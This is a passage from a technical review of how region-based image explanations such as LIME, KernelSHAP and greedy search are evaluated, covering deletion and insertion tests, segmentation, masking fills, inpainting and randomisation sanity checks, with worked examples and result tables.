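| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 5,000 | 0.6083 | 0.2429 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.2617 | 1,536 | 0.6128 | 0.2233 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 1,736 | 0.7926 | 0.1449 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1625 | 872 | 0.7672 | 0.1556 | 908 |

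Greedy search has the best results in all four test columns, and PhaseWin comes close with about half the queries. An average of about 1,740 queries corresponds to roughly 41 regions, so SLIC rarely returned all 50.

The differences are much larger than those between RISE, LIME and Grad-CAM in the pixel tests of Petsiuk and colleagues. But this comparison didn't include LIME or KernelSHAP. RISE and HSIC didn't score the SLIC regions directly, so Gu and colleagues had to convert the pixel maps to region scores, and they don't say whether they used sums or means. Greedy search worked on exactly the regions that the test later removed. Running LIME on the same regions with the same number of queries would show how much of greedy search's lead comes from searching and how much from using the same regions as the test.

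### What aggregation loses

A defender of pixel methods can object that the protocol discards their main advantage. The ten-pixel picture with the concentrated classifier shows how large the loss can be. In the pixel test, a perfect pixel map gets a deletion score of 0.145, while LIME averages 0.475. Summing the map's values within each region gives the order B, A, C, and both explanations then score 0.475 on the area axis. The score no longer reflects that the map identified the single pixel of B that matters.

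*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) makes the same point about IROF. A method that finds the few pixels with the largest effect may do very well on pixel deletion but less well on IROF, and the reverse may be true of a method that finds the right regions.

The usual reply is that most of this detail has little meaning in photographs. *Relational Local Explanations* (2022) chose IROF because a single pixel has minimal influence, so groups of pixels allow a fairer comparison. Rieger and Hansen also provide experimental support. In forty pictures, they hid the tenth of the regions that a gradient map ranked highest, and tested whether the class score fell more than with randomly chosen regions. They then did the same with an equal number of single pixels. With the mean colour as the fill, the p-value was 0.0000036 for regions and 0.042 for pixels, so the region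 test distinguished the map from chance much more clearly. With a black fill, the p-values were 0.12 for regions and 0.062 for pixels, so neither test found a clear difference and regions had no advantage. A low p-value also shows only that a test is sensitive, and the test may still miss something that the pixel map gets right.

If both tests use the same fill, a random order of regions gets the same insertion and deletion score on average, for any classifier. In *PhaseWin*, the plain gradient method had an insertion score of 0.4404 and a deletion score of 0.4783 on CLIP ViT-L/14, so its order was slightly worse than random. The gradients may explain this network poorly, or combining them into region scores may have removed the useful information. Running the original maps through a pixel test as well would help to show which. The common-partition protocol supports conclusions about which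 regions a method ranks highly, which is only part of a pixel method's output.

### When the search optimises the test

A different objection to greedy search is that it directly optimises what the test measures. With equal steps, the average of F over all stages of the order is the insertion score minus the deletion score, plus a constant. At each step, the search chooses the region that most improves the next term in the test result, so we should expect it to score well. The risk is the one described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it directly.

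Zhou and Shah (2022) take the opposite view in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They suggest that researchers who accept a test as a measure of explanation quality might as well search for the explanation that does best on it. They tried this with a classifier that decides whether film reviews are positive, using words in place of regions and optimizing the same difference between average insertion and deletion scores. Beam search, which kept the 100 best partial orders at each step instead of one, reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for random orders.

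They then looked for signs that the search had merely exploited the test.

- **Other tests.** Removing words in the searched order changed the classifier's answer after 25.2 per cent of the words, against 28.1 per cent for LIME. But when they compared the ranking with the effect of removing each word alone, LIME's correlation was higher, 0.527 against 0.438.
- **Disturbed rankings.** If the search had found orders that work only by coincidence, small changes should ruin them. Adding noise to the ranks lowered the searched explanation's results slightly faster than the others on two measures, but it still had the best results on its target.
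- **Planted evidence.** Zhou and Shah retrained classifiers on reviews with random labels and inserted words that gave the label away. With single inserted words, both the search and LIME found them every time. With whole inserted sentences, the search did better than LIME when only one class had them (0.92 against 0.84 of the words found) and worse when both classes did (0.67 against 0.72).

This is good evidence that, for short texts, optimising the test doesn't produce nonsense. The planted evidence is the most convincing part, because the search had no access to the right answer. But there the search does only about as well as LIME, without the clear lead it has on the measure it optimises. Pictures may also be harder, since deleting a word leaves a fairly ordinary sentence, while a few regions on a plain fill look unlike anything in the training data.

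In *PhaseWin*, greedy search has a large lead on insertion and deletion but not on μ-fidelity, which checks whether the scores of random groups of regions or pixels predict the drop in the class score when those groups are hidden. On CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search's μ-fidelity was 0.1743, higher than RISE's 0.1509 but lower than the 0.1881 of the plain gradient method, whose order of regions had been worse than random.

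The results are more worrying for pictures that CLIP misclassified, where Gu and colleagues also searched for regions that support the correct class. The score for that class peaked at 0.74 on average during insertion, compared with 0.45 for RISE. The search may have found real evidence that other parts of the picture had outweighed, or it may have found combinations of visible regions and fill that happen to raise the score. Gu and colleagues' case studies suggest that the second explanation applies at least sometimes. In the three cases where greedy search beat PhaseWin by the widest margin, they found that greedy search had picked up small, noisy fragments that the model responded to, and a coarser segmentation removed most of the gap.

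A greedy result is still a useful reference value because it shows a score that an order of these regions can reach with this fill, though it isn't a strict upper limit. Greedy search has a well-known guarantee when a quantity never falls as the set grows and has diminishing returns, so that a region adds less the more regions are already in the set. Gu and colleagues prove that F can have diminishing returns only if the regions don't interact in F. This is because F(X) and F(U∖X) always add up to the same total, so diminishing returns for one set would force increasing returns for its complement.

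A tester can check whether a region order found by search reflects the classifier or only the test by replaying it with a fill that the search never used. If the order no longer scores better than LIME's, the search had adapted to the fill.

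## How much of a score comes from segmentation and masking?

An explanation can do well on a region test because it identifies the parts of the image that the classifier relies on. It can also do well because the segmentation produced regions that are convenient to remove, or because masking disrupts the classifier so much that the class score collapses regardless of the order in which regions are removed. All three lower the deletion score, but only the first reflects the quality of the explanation.

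The ten-pixel picture shows what a convenient segmentation can do. For the concentrated classifier, the best order of regions A, B and C has a deletion score of 0.425 on the area axis. Suppose another segmentation gives B's one important pixel a region of its own, leaves A as it is, puts C's two contributing pixels together and collects the five pixels that contribute nothing in a fourth region. The region scores are then 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0, and the deletion score is

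0.1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.165

Both explanations score their regions correctly and use the best possible order, so the difference of 0.26 comes entirely from where the region borders are.

### Scanned documents divided in nine ways

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* describes an experiment that changes LIME's segmentation but not its other settings or the classifier. The classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. The explained pages are invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that look alike and that the network often confuses. For each page, LIME made between 100 and 8,000 copies with regions masked in black, then fitted a linear model without a penalty to them.

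Two of the nine segmentations come from the standard programs Quickshift and SLIC. The third is the text boxes alone, and the fourth is a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells. The other five keep the text boxes and divide the rest of the page with increasingly fine grids, starting with a single cell.

In the table, consistency is the average rank correlation between the region scores of repeated runs, each with new random copies. R² measures how well the surrogate fits. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Both tests use the same fill, so a random order of regions would average zero in that column.

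| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid, no boxes | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Boxes, rest as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
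| Boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

The article's text and table give different values for deletion. The text gives 0.389 for the 4 by 4 grid and swaps the values for Quickshift and SLIC. The figures above come from the table.

The number of regions explains differences in consistency better than how closely the regions match the document's structure. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations are more stable when the regions match that structure, but the grid has the highest consistency even though it cuts through words and columns. Consistency falls steadily as finer grids add regions, and the article also shows this relationship page by page. With more regions, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number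 of copies, and many unimportant regions have nearly equal scores that a little noise can reorder.

Quickshift's insertion score is almost as low as its deletion score of 0.073, so LIME's ordering of the regions is hardly better than random. The deletion score looks good on its own, and the article takes it as a sign that the network loses confidence when LIME's top regions disappear. But the class score must be close to zero during most of both tests, whichever regions are visible. We would expect this if the network no longer recognizes a page with scattered black fragments as an invoice. The same problem affects LIME when it computes the explanation, because about half the regions are black in a typical copy.

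### The page outside the boxes

Text boxes alone have by far the best insertion and deletion scores. These scores may depend on how the blank paper outside the boxes was handled, which the article doesn't specify. Its definition of a segmentation assigns every pixel to a region, which doesn't fit the boxes-only version.

The scores suggest that the rest of the page stayed visible. If it had been black throughout, insertion would have restored text boxes on a black page. The version that treats the rest of the page as one region also does this until it restores that region, and it scores only 0.179. An insertion score of 0.764 on black pages would therefore be hard to explain, unless LIME ranked the boxes very differently in the two versions.

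The insertion score of 0.764 is probably due in part to the visible page. The white paper could help each time a line of text is restored, because the line then appears in a setting like those in the network's training images. The page wouldn't have given insertion a high starting point, though. Insertion starts from the picture at which deletion ends, white paper with black boxes over the text, and the deletion score of 0.031 is so low that class scores near that end can hardly have been high. To find out how much the page contributes, a tester could restore the boxes in the same order twice, once with the rest of the page visible and once with it black.

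The version that treats the rest of the page as one region has the best fit of the nine but does worse than a random order in the deletion test. One possible reason is that LIME's copies hide about half of the text boxes, whereas deletion starts from a page with all its text. The blank paper may affect the class score differently in these two cases.

The best evidence that the text boxes helped LIME find the right parts comes from a smaller check on the class-specific identification codes that many RVL-CDIP documents carry. According to *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, earlier studies found that networks rely on these codes in 25 to 50 per cent of predictions, and that accuracy drops substantially when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC regions, the code was in the top five on only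 five of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. A code covers little area, so SLIC tends to merge it with the paper around it.

Covering the codes changes the network's answers, which gives this check outside support. But the check is one-sided because it starts from the pages where text boxes ranked the code first and leaves out pages where only SLIC found it.

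### Changing one step at a time

The document study does not establish how the effect of segmentation compares with that of other choices. Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling, mask smoothing and region-scoring formula on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The tests took close to a billion classifier queries.

Their metric, symmetric relevance gain, is the difference between two masking orders, as in PnPXAI's two-way deletion test. For each order, the probability of the original class is averaged over ten equal stages, from untouched to fully masked. The gain is the average when the least important pixels are masked first minus the average when the most important are masked first. The table gives the gain in percentage points, averaged over all combinations that share the settings shown.

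| Change | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid to SLIC, one score per region | 15.0 to 17.4 | 14.6 to 17.5 |
| One score per region to smoothed pixel scores, on the grid | 15.0 to 16.8 | 14.6 to 16.7 |
| 50 to 400 random copies | 6.8 to 24.1 | 6.8 to 22.3 |
| KernelSHAP-style to random sampling, 4,000 or 8,000 copies | 18.2 to 25.8 | 18.8 to 24.0 |

Replacing LIME's formula with KernelSHAP's changes the result by 0.1 points on SLIC regions, while replacing the grid with SLIC adds 2.4 points for LIME. This supports the article's main claim that segmentation matters more than the formula. But the number and choice of masked copies matter far more than either. With 50 random copies, the regression has 50 data points and 50 unknowns (49 region scores and an intercept), so it can fit the copies exactly and still be wrong about other pictures.

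Random sampling did better even for KernelSHAP, whose own sampling starts with copies that hide or show very few regions. The test may partly explain this, because most of its stages use heavily but not completely masked pictures, and random sampling produces more copies of that kind.

Pihlgren and Främling ran the test on pixels, so their software had to break ties between pixels in the same region, using an arbitrary fixed order. This probably had a limited effect, because each stage removes the equivalent of about five grid cells and cuts through few of them. The more important limitation is that all segmentations aimed for 49 regions and all masks used the same colour, so the results don't show how much either choice affects the score.

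The number of regions mattered in an experiment by Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), whose paper *Making Sense of Dependence* introduced the HSIC method. They explained MobileNetV2's predictions for 1,000 pictures using grids of different sizes and averaged 27 runs for each size.

| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
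| 10 × 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

A finer grid improved deletion scores but worsened insertion scores. Novello and colleagues explain that sharp maps score better on deletion because the decisive spot is removed early, while spread-out maps score better on insertion because useful context is restored along with that spot. Noise may also contribute, since smaller cells need more masked copies of the image for an equally precise estimate.

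Insertion scores in this experiment differ by 0.062 between the coarsest and finest grids. In the paper's main comparison on the same network, the scores of LIME, KernelSHAP and two versions of HSIC differ by at most 0.011, ranging from 0.381 to 0.392. A tester could therefore change how these methods rank on insertion by choosing a different grid for one of them.

### Regions shaped like objects

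*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compares several segmentation techniques for LIME on biological images. More recent work replaces the usual segmentation programs with large networks trained to outline objects. DSEG-LIME, introduced in *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), uses a network called Segment Anything (SAM). It discards segments of fewer than 500 pixels, arranges the rest in a hierarchy of objects and parts, and gives LIME the top level. It assigns any uncovered area to the nearest segment.

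They compared it with ordinary segmentation programs on 100 ImageNet pictures, adjusting those programs to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 on average. Each explanation consisted of at most three regions. In one check, they hid these regions and counted how often the prediction changed.

| Network | Changed predictions, SAM regions | Changed predictions, SLIC regions |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 |
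| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 |
| ConvNext | 67 | 64 |

SAM regions did better for every network, but their lead ranged from 33 pictures on EfficientNetB4 to three on ConvNext. The explanations from SAM regions also hid two to five percentage points more of the picture, which could account for much of the lead on ConvNext but hardly for the one on EfficientNetB4.

The large lead seems to come from hiding a complete object at once. When Knab and colleagues let the method split the most important objects into parts, hiding the explanation changed 45 of EfficientNetB4's predictions, compared with 39 for SLIC. When only the explanation was visible, the network kept its prediction for 63 pictures, compared with 74 for SLIC. A region that covers a whole dog is likely to matter to a dog classifier, and SAM draws that region without using the classifier. LIME still has to choose it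 from about 21 regions, but the choice is easy if the dog is the only large object.

Another test removed regions in order of importance until the prediction changed, and measured the area under the class score, which can exceed 1 and is better when lower. On EfficientNetB4 with plain LIME, SAM regions scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81. With three variants of LIME, SAM regions scored between 0.44 and 0.50, much better than SLIC's 0.81 or 0.82. All four networks show a similar drop from plain LIME to its variants with SAM regions, but not with SLIC. Knab and colleagues don't explain this drop, and their other measures barely change between the variants, so this test is weak evidence for either segmentation.

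Results with the newer SAM 2 are similar. On 50 pictures, hiding the explanation changed 34 predictions, compared with 21 for SLIC, and the area under the class score was again worse with plain LIME (0.98 against 0.68). In a survey of 87 people, explanations from SAM regions got an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, and the next best got 3.25. People evidently prefer explanations that follow the outlines of objects, but their ratings don't measure what the classifier relies on.

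### When masked pictures mislead the classifier

Masking can make a picture look like something else to a classifier. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel-wide square patches blacked out. With a quarter of each picture black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original ones. With half black, predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of important content can't be the main reason.

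Blacking out parts of a picture can itself affect a classifier's output, an effect called missingness bias. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole picture, so black patches with sharp borders produce signals of their own. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes each one as a separate item, called a token, together with its position. A tester can leave out the tokens of hidden patches without putting anything in their place. The small transformer ViT-S kept most of its predictions when tokens were left out this way, even with large parts of the picture missing.

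The bias affects both LIME and the tests of its results. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the top regions for every pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones. They then removed the top regions of four explanations:

- the network's own LIME explanation
- that of an identical network trained from another random start
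- that of the other type of network
- a random explanation

All four explanations changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. The transformer's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, followed by its twin's, and the other two had little effect.

A low deletion score for a convolutional network may therefore be very weak evidence about the explanation. But the bias does not necessarily hide every difference. Rieger and Hansen's test, described in the previous section, distinguished a gradient map from chance when the fill was the mean colour, but not when it was black.

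Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half of their patches blacked out reduced the bias considerably. However, the retrained network is a new classifier that may rely on different parts of the picture, so a test on it does not check explanations of the original. Leaving out tokens avoids retraining, but it works only for transformers and only for regions made of whole patches. To test a SLIC region this way, one would first have to round its outline to the nearest patches.

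### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another way to make masked pictures look natural is inpainting, in which a second network generates content for the hidden area. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) introduces LILI, a version of LIME that fills hidden regions using the inpainting network LaMa. In one example, a picture classified as a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME did not with any of eight simple fills, including black and the region's mean colour. A plain fill can fail because it resembles what it replaces, or because the outline of the filled region still shows what was there.

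The study measured how natural the masked pictures look by comparing 50,000 of them with 10,000 real photographs. It used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features inside a classifier. Lower values mean greater similarity. LILI scored 6.7, while LIME's mean-colour masking scored 30.5. LIME-G, the earlier inpainting version by Agarwal and Nguyen, scored 56.5, so its inpainted pictures were less like real photographs than pictures masked with plain colour.

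Realistic content is a poor replacement if it restores the object that was meant to be hidden. An inpainting network that painted every hidden object back in would get an excellent distance, but LIME would conclude that no object mattered. In one example, LaMa redrew three rose hips from traces left at the edge of the mask. LILI therefore enlarges each mask by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, objects disappeared in the published examples and the class probability fell sharply. However, hiding one region now also hides a strip of its neighbours, so the region's score no longer refers to that region alone.

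The study evaluates explanations with a test that uses no fill. It keeps all regions whose score exceeds some fraction of the highest score, cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them, enlarges this crop to the network's input size and runs the classifier on it. If a is the crop's share of the picture's area and p is the class probability, the result is

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a crop covering a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.80 scores −1.16. A crop covering a twentieth with a probability of 0.40 scores −2.08, so a small crop can score better even if the classifier gives it a much lower probability. The study repeats this for 20 fractions between 0 and 0.95.

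LILI did better than LIME and LIME-G on this measure over 100 pictures. Because the test masks nothing, LILI can't have benefited from using the same fill as the test. But a rectangular crop favours explanations whose regions lie close together. If a classifier relies on two things in opposite corners, a correct explanation requires a crop of almost the entire picture and scores poorly.

### The advantage of a matching fill

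When LIME masks regions in grey, its scores estimate how the class score changes when grey replaces each region. A deletion test with grey fill measures almost the same thing, using images very similar to those LIME was fitted to. If a method uses another fill, the same test measures the effect of a replacement that the method's scores were not meant to estimate.

The fill used to hide regions can change which region LIME ranks first. Suppose a picture has two uniform halves. The left half has a brightness of 0.6, which the classifier multiplies by 1, and the right half has a brightness of 1.0, which it multiplies by 0.4. The class score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. With black fill, which has a brightness of 0, hiding the left half lowers the score by 0.6 and hiding the right half lowers it by 0.4, so LIME ranks the left half first. With grey fill, which has a brightness of 0.5, the drops are 0.1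 and 0.2, so LIME ranks the right half first.

| Explanation | Deletion test with black | Deletion test with grey |
|---|---|---|
| LIME fitted with black (left, right) | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| LIME fitted with grey (right, left) | 0.550 | 0.825 |

Each explanation is exactly right for its own fill and scores best on the test that uses that fill. A gradient method masks nothing, but it would rank the halves by their multipliers, left first, so it would score better on the test with black fill and worse on the one with grey. LIME's default is to fill each region with its mean colour, which would leave this picture unchanged and give both halves a score of zero.

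Published comparisons also match the explanation method's fill to the test's. The document study used black for both LIME and the tests, and Novello and colleagues did the same for HSIC. This is a problem for comparisons with gradient methods, but not for comparisons between methods that all use the test's fill, such as LIME on different segmentations.

### How reliable are the tests?

If segmentation and fill influence scores this much, the tests themselves need checking. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked such metrics using ideas of reliability from psychological testing. A reliable metric should rank explanation methods similarly from one picture to the next, and metrics meant to measure the same quality should agree. They found that saliency metrics can fail both requirements, and that how researchers calculate a metric can significantly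 affect its results.

Pihlgren and Främling chose symmetric relevance gain because Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had found that removal tests in a single direction rank explanations inconsistently when the fill changes. They had also found that the difference between the two directions is more reliable. Subtracting helps because a fill that makes the class score collapse regardless of removal order lowers both curves. The difference then approaches zero, as it does for Quickshift on documents, so the tester doesn't mistake the collapse for a good explanation.

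Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't correct for convenient regions. In the ten-pixel picture, the difference is 0.15 for the best order of A, B and C, and 0.67 for the best order of the other four regions.

### Controls

The most useful control is to score the same regions in random order, using the same fill. If random orders do almost as well on deletion as the explanation does, most of the explanation's score comes from masking. With 50 regions, 20 random orders take just under 1,000 queries per picture, about as many as LIME itself.

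To correct for convenient regions as well, the tester needs an estimate of the best score that these regions allow, for instance from greedy search. The explanation's share of the possible improvement in deletion is then

(random − explanation) / (random − best)

For the ten-pixel picture, a random order averages 0.50 with either segmentation. The best order has raw scores of 0.425 and 0.165, but its share is 1 with both. LIME's order for the original regions (B, A, C) scores 0.475, which gives it a share of one third. In a real network, greedy search can exploit the fill, so the share is only as reliable as the estimate of the best score. The share also becomes unstable when the random and best scores are close together.

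A fair comparison between segmentations requires explanations that hide equal areas. For object-shaped regions, the tester can add an explanation that ignores the classifier, such as the largest segment near the centre of the picture. If this scores as well as LIME on the same regions, most of LIME's score comes from the segmentation.

Jain and colleagues used another network's explanation as a control, which is stricter than using a random order. The other network's explanation usually highlights sensible parts of the picture too, so an explanation that beats it must contain something specific to the classifier under test.

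Crossing the fills shows how much of a score comes from using the same fill in the explanation and the test. The tester computes each explanation with several fills, runs the test with each of them, and reports the full table, as in the example with two halves. Pairs with different fills give the fairer comparison, and the test should include at least one fill that none of the methods used. If an inpainting network produces that fill, the tester also has to check that the hidden object is gone.

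## What do randomisation checks show for region explanations?

Randomisation checks measure how much an explanation changes when the classifier loses what it has learned. They test explanation methods, whereas the similarly named checks of Tomsett and colleagues test the metrics used to evaluate explanations.

LIME and KernelSHAP will almost certainly pass randomisation checks, because they work entirely from the classifier's scores. A failed check can also be misleading, because some features of a region explanation come from the picture and stay the same for any classifier.

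### The two original tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed both tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The parameter randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random numbers and has two main versions. Cascading randomisation starts at the output and works down through the network until no learned weights remain, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. Independent randomisation randomises one layer's weights at a time and keeps the other layers as trained, to show which layers the explanation depends on.

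In the label randomisation test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they classified more than 95 per cent of the training pictures correctly, though the networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. If the explanations for such a network resemble those for a normally trained one, the explanations don't depend on the relationship between pictures and labels.

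Adebayo and colleagues used three measures of similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it on both signed and absolute attributions. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and identical maps score 1. The third measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the strength and direction of the edges in each part of a map.

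The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed above zero. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces images very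 similar to some saliency maps. A plausible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a method depends on the classifier.

### Objections and revisions

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can determine the result of a randomisation check. Each MNIST picture, for example, shows a single handwritten digit on an empty background, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Correct maps of the trained and random networks could then look alike, and that similarity would not be evidence against the explanation method.

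Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps over several tasks for which the same picture could have served:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for picture x and network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test uses only the natural task.

In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld combined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one photograph in each pair determine the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77 per cent. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the randomisation check. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it shows that a method can fail the check on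 one task and pass it on another. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

The original failures are also in doubt. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, report that Adebayo referred them to a 2020 paper by Sixt and colleagues. According to that paper, the original test used flawed implementations of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

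Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised cascading randomisation. While the lower layers still have their learned weights, the features that respond strongly to a picture tend to keep influencing the output, which limits how much even a correct explanation can change. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps do well on the test, and concluded that it shouldn't be used to rank methods. In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two fixes. One averages explanations over noisy copies of the picture. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids measures such as SSIM.

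Newer work still uses the original form of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomisation to a transformer called HiT and compares the maps before and after by absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

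### Why a surrogate almost has to pass

A gradient method uses the network's weights directly and can do so incorrectly, so a randomisation check can catch a real error. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the class scores the network gives to masked copies of the image. Randomising the network normally changes those scores, so the region scores generally change too.

The test can therefore detect few faults. Suppose a bug mixes up the region scores in the ten-pixel picture, so that A gets B's score, B gets C's and C gets A's. The explanation is wrong for every classifier whose region scores differ, but it passes the test because it changes with the weights as much as the correct one does. A program that ignored the classifier and returned new random numbers on every run would also pass.

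A surrogate can also stay the same for a good reason. For example, it gives the same region scores for the concentrated and the even classifier because their region totals are equal. If randomising a layer doesn't change the class scores, LIME should return the same explanation. Sriram and Conati's criterion requires an explanation to respond to every layer. They assume that all layers are critical for the predictions, but note that some preliminary work casts doubt on this.

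### What comes from the picture

Region borders are the most visible feature that randomisation leaves unchanged. The piecewise-constant maps for a trained and a random network have the same outlines and differ only in the values inside them.

HOG measures edges, and the only edges in a piecewise-constant map are the region borders. In common versions of HOG, an edge has the same direction whichever side is brighter, so two maps can agree closely even if one ranks the regions in the opposite order. The agreement is weaker where neighbouring regions have nearly equal scores in one of the maps, because the border between them is faint.

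SSIM has a different problem. Inside a region, both maps are flat, so SSIM finds no difference in pattern or contrast. Only the brightness term remains. If the region has the score a in one map and b in the other, this term is approximately

2ab / (a² + b²)

Suppose B's score in the ten-pixel picture falls from 0.50 to 0.20 and C's rises from 0.20 to 0.50, while A stays at 0.30. This reverses the order of the regions, giving a rank correlation of −1. The term is 1 for A and 0.69 for B and C, so the average over the ten pixels is 0.75 if we ignore windows that cross a border.

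Even unrelated scores can give a high SSIM. If a and b are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the term 2ab/(a² + b²) averages ln 2, or about 0.69. This applies only to maps whose values are all positive, for example after rescaling, because scores with opposite signs make the term negative.

Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their measures by comparing maps with random noise, and found similarities very close to zero. But their noise had a separate value for every pixel. A region map needs a control that keeps the regions and shuffles their scores.

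The fill can also keep region scores similar after a network's weights are randomised. By default, LIME fills a masked region with its mean colour, so a perfectly uniform region doesn't change and should score zero for every classifier. Regions with strong texture change more when masked, so they can get larger scores even from a random network.

Region size has a similar effect. If a classifier adds up pixel contributions that are independent random numbers around zero, the typical magnitude of a region's score grows with the square root of its number of pixels, so B's score would typically be about 1.6 times as large as A's in magnitude. The signs would be random, so the rank correlation between a trained network's signed scores and those of a random classifier would average zero over many such classifiers. With absolute values, the correlation would be positive if the trained network relies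 on large regions.

### When the random classifier hardly responds

A randomised network may give almost the same output for every picture. With 1,000 classes, each might have a probability of about 0.001. If masking a region changes a class's raw score by 0.1, the probability of that class changes by only about 0.0001. LIME's region scores are then tiny, and partly noise from its random sampling.

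Heatmap programs often rescale each map so that its largest value becomes 1, which hides the collapse in scores after randomisation. Suppose regions A, B and C have scores of 0.00002, −0.00001 and 0.00001 after randomisation. Rescaled, they become 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the map looks as strong as the original. The reader can see that the explanation has changed, but not the more important change, that the classifier has almost stopped responding to the regions.

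Rescaling also breaks KernelSHAP's additivity constraint, which fixes the total of the region scores. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar problem for integrated gradients, whose attributions also have a fixed total, but argue that it doesn't affect how people see the maps. For a numerical comparison, a tester should report the size of the region scores before rescaling. Explaining raw class scores instead of probabilities can make small effects easier to measure.

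Label randomisation may avoid this problem, since a network that has memorised random labels can still make confident predictions. But it requires training a second network, which takes a lot of computation for large image datasets.

### Rank correlation over regions and over pixels

Suppose that randomising one layer changes the scores of A, B and C from 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20. B stays first, while A and C swap places. With d regions, and δⱼ as the difference between region j's two ranks, Spearman's correlation is

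1 − 6 Σⱼ δⱼ² / [d(d² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.50

A program that compares the heatmaps works with ten pixels instead. Tied pixels share the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Region | Pixels | Average rank before | Average rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 7 |

The correlation between these ranks is 55/70, or about 0.79. It is higher because B, which kept its rank, contains half the pixels. If A and B had swapped ranks instead, the correlation would have been 0.50 over both regions and pixels. The pixel correlation therefore depends on the size of the regions that change rank, even though the surrogate scored each region only once.

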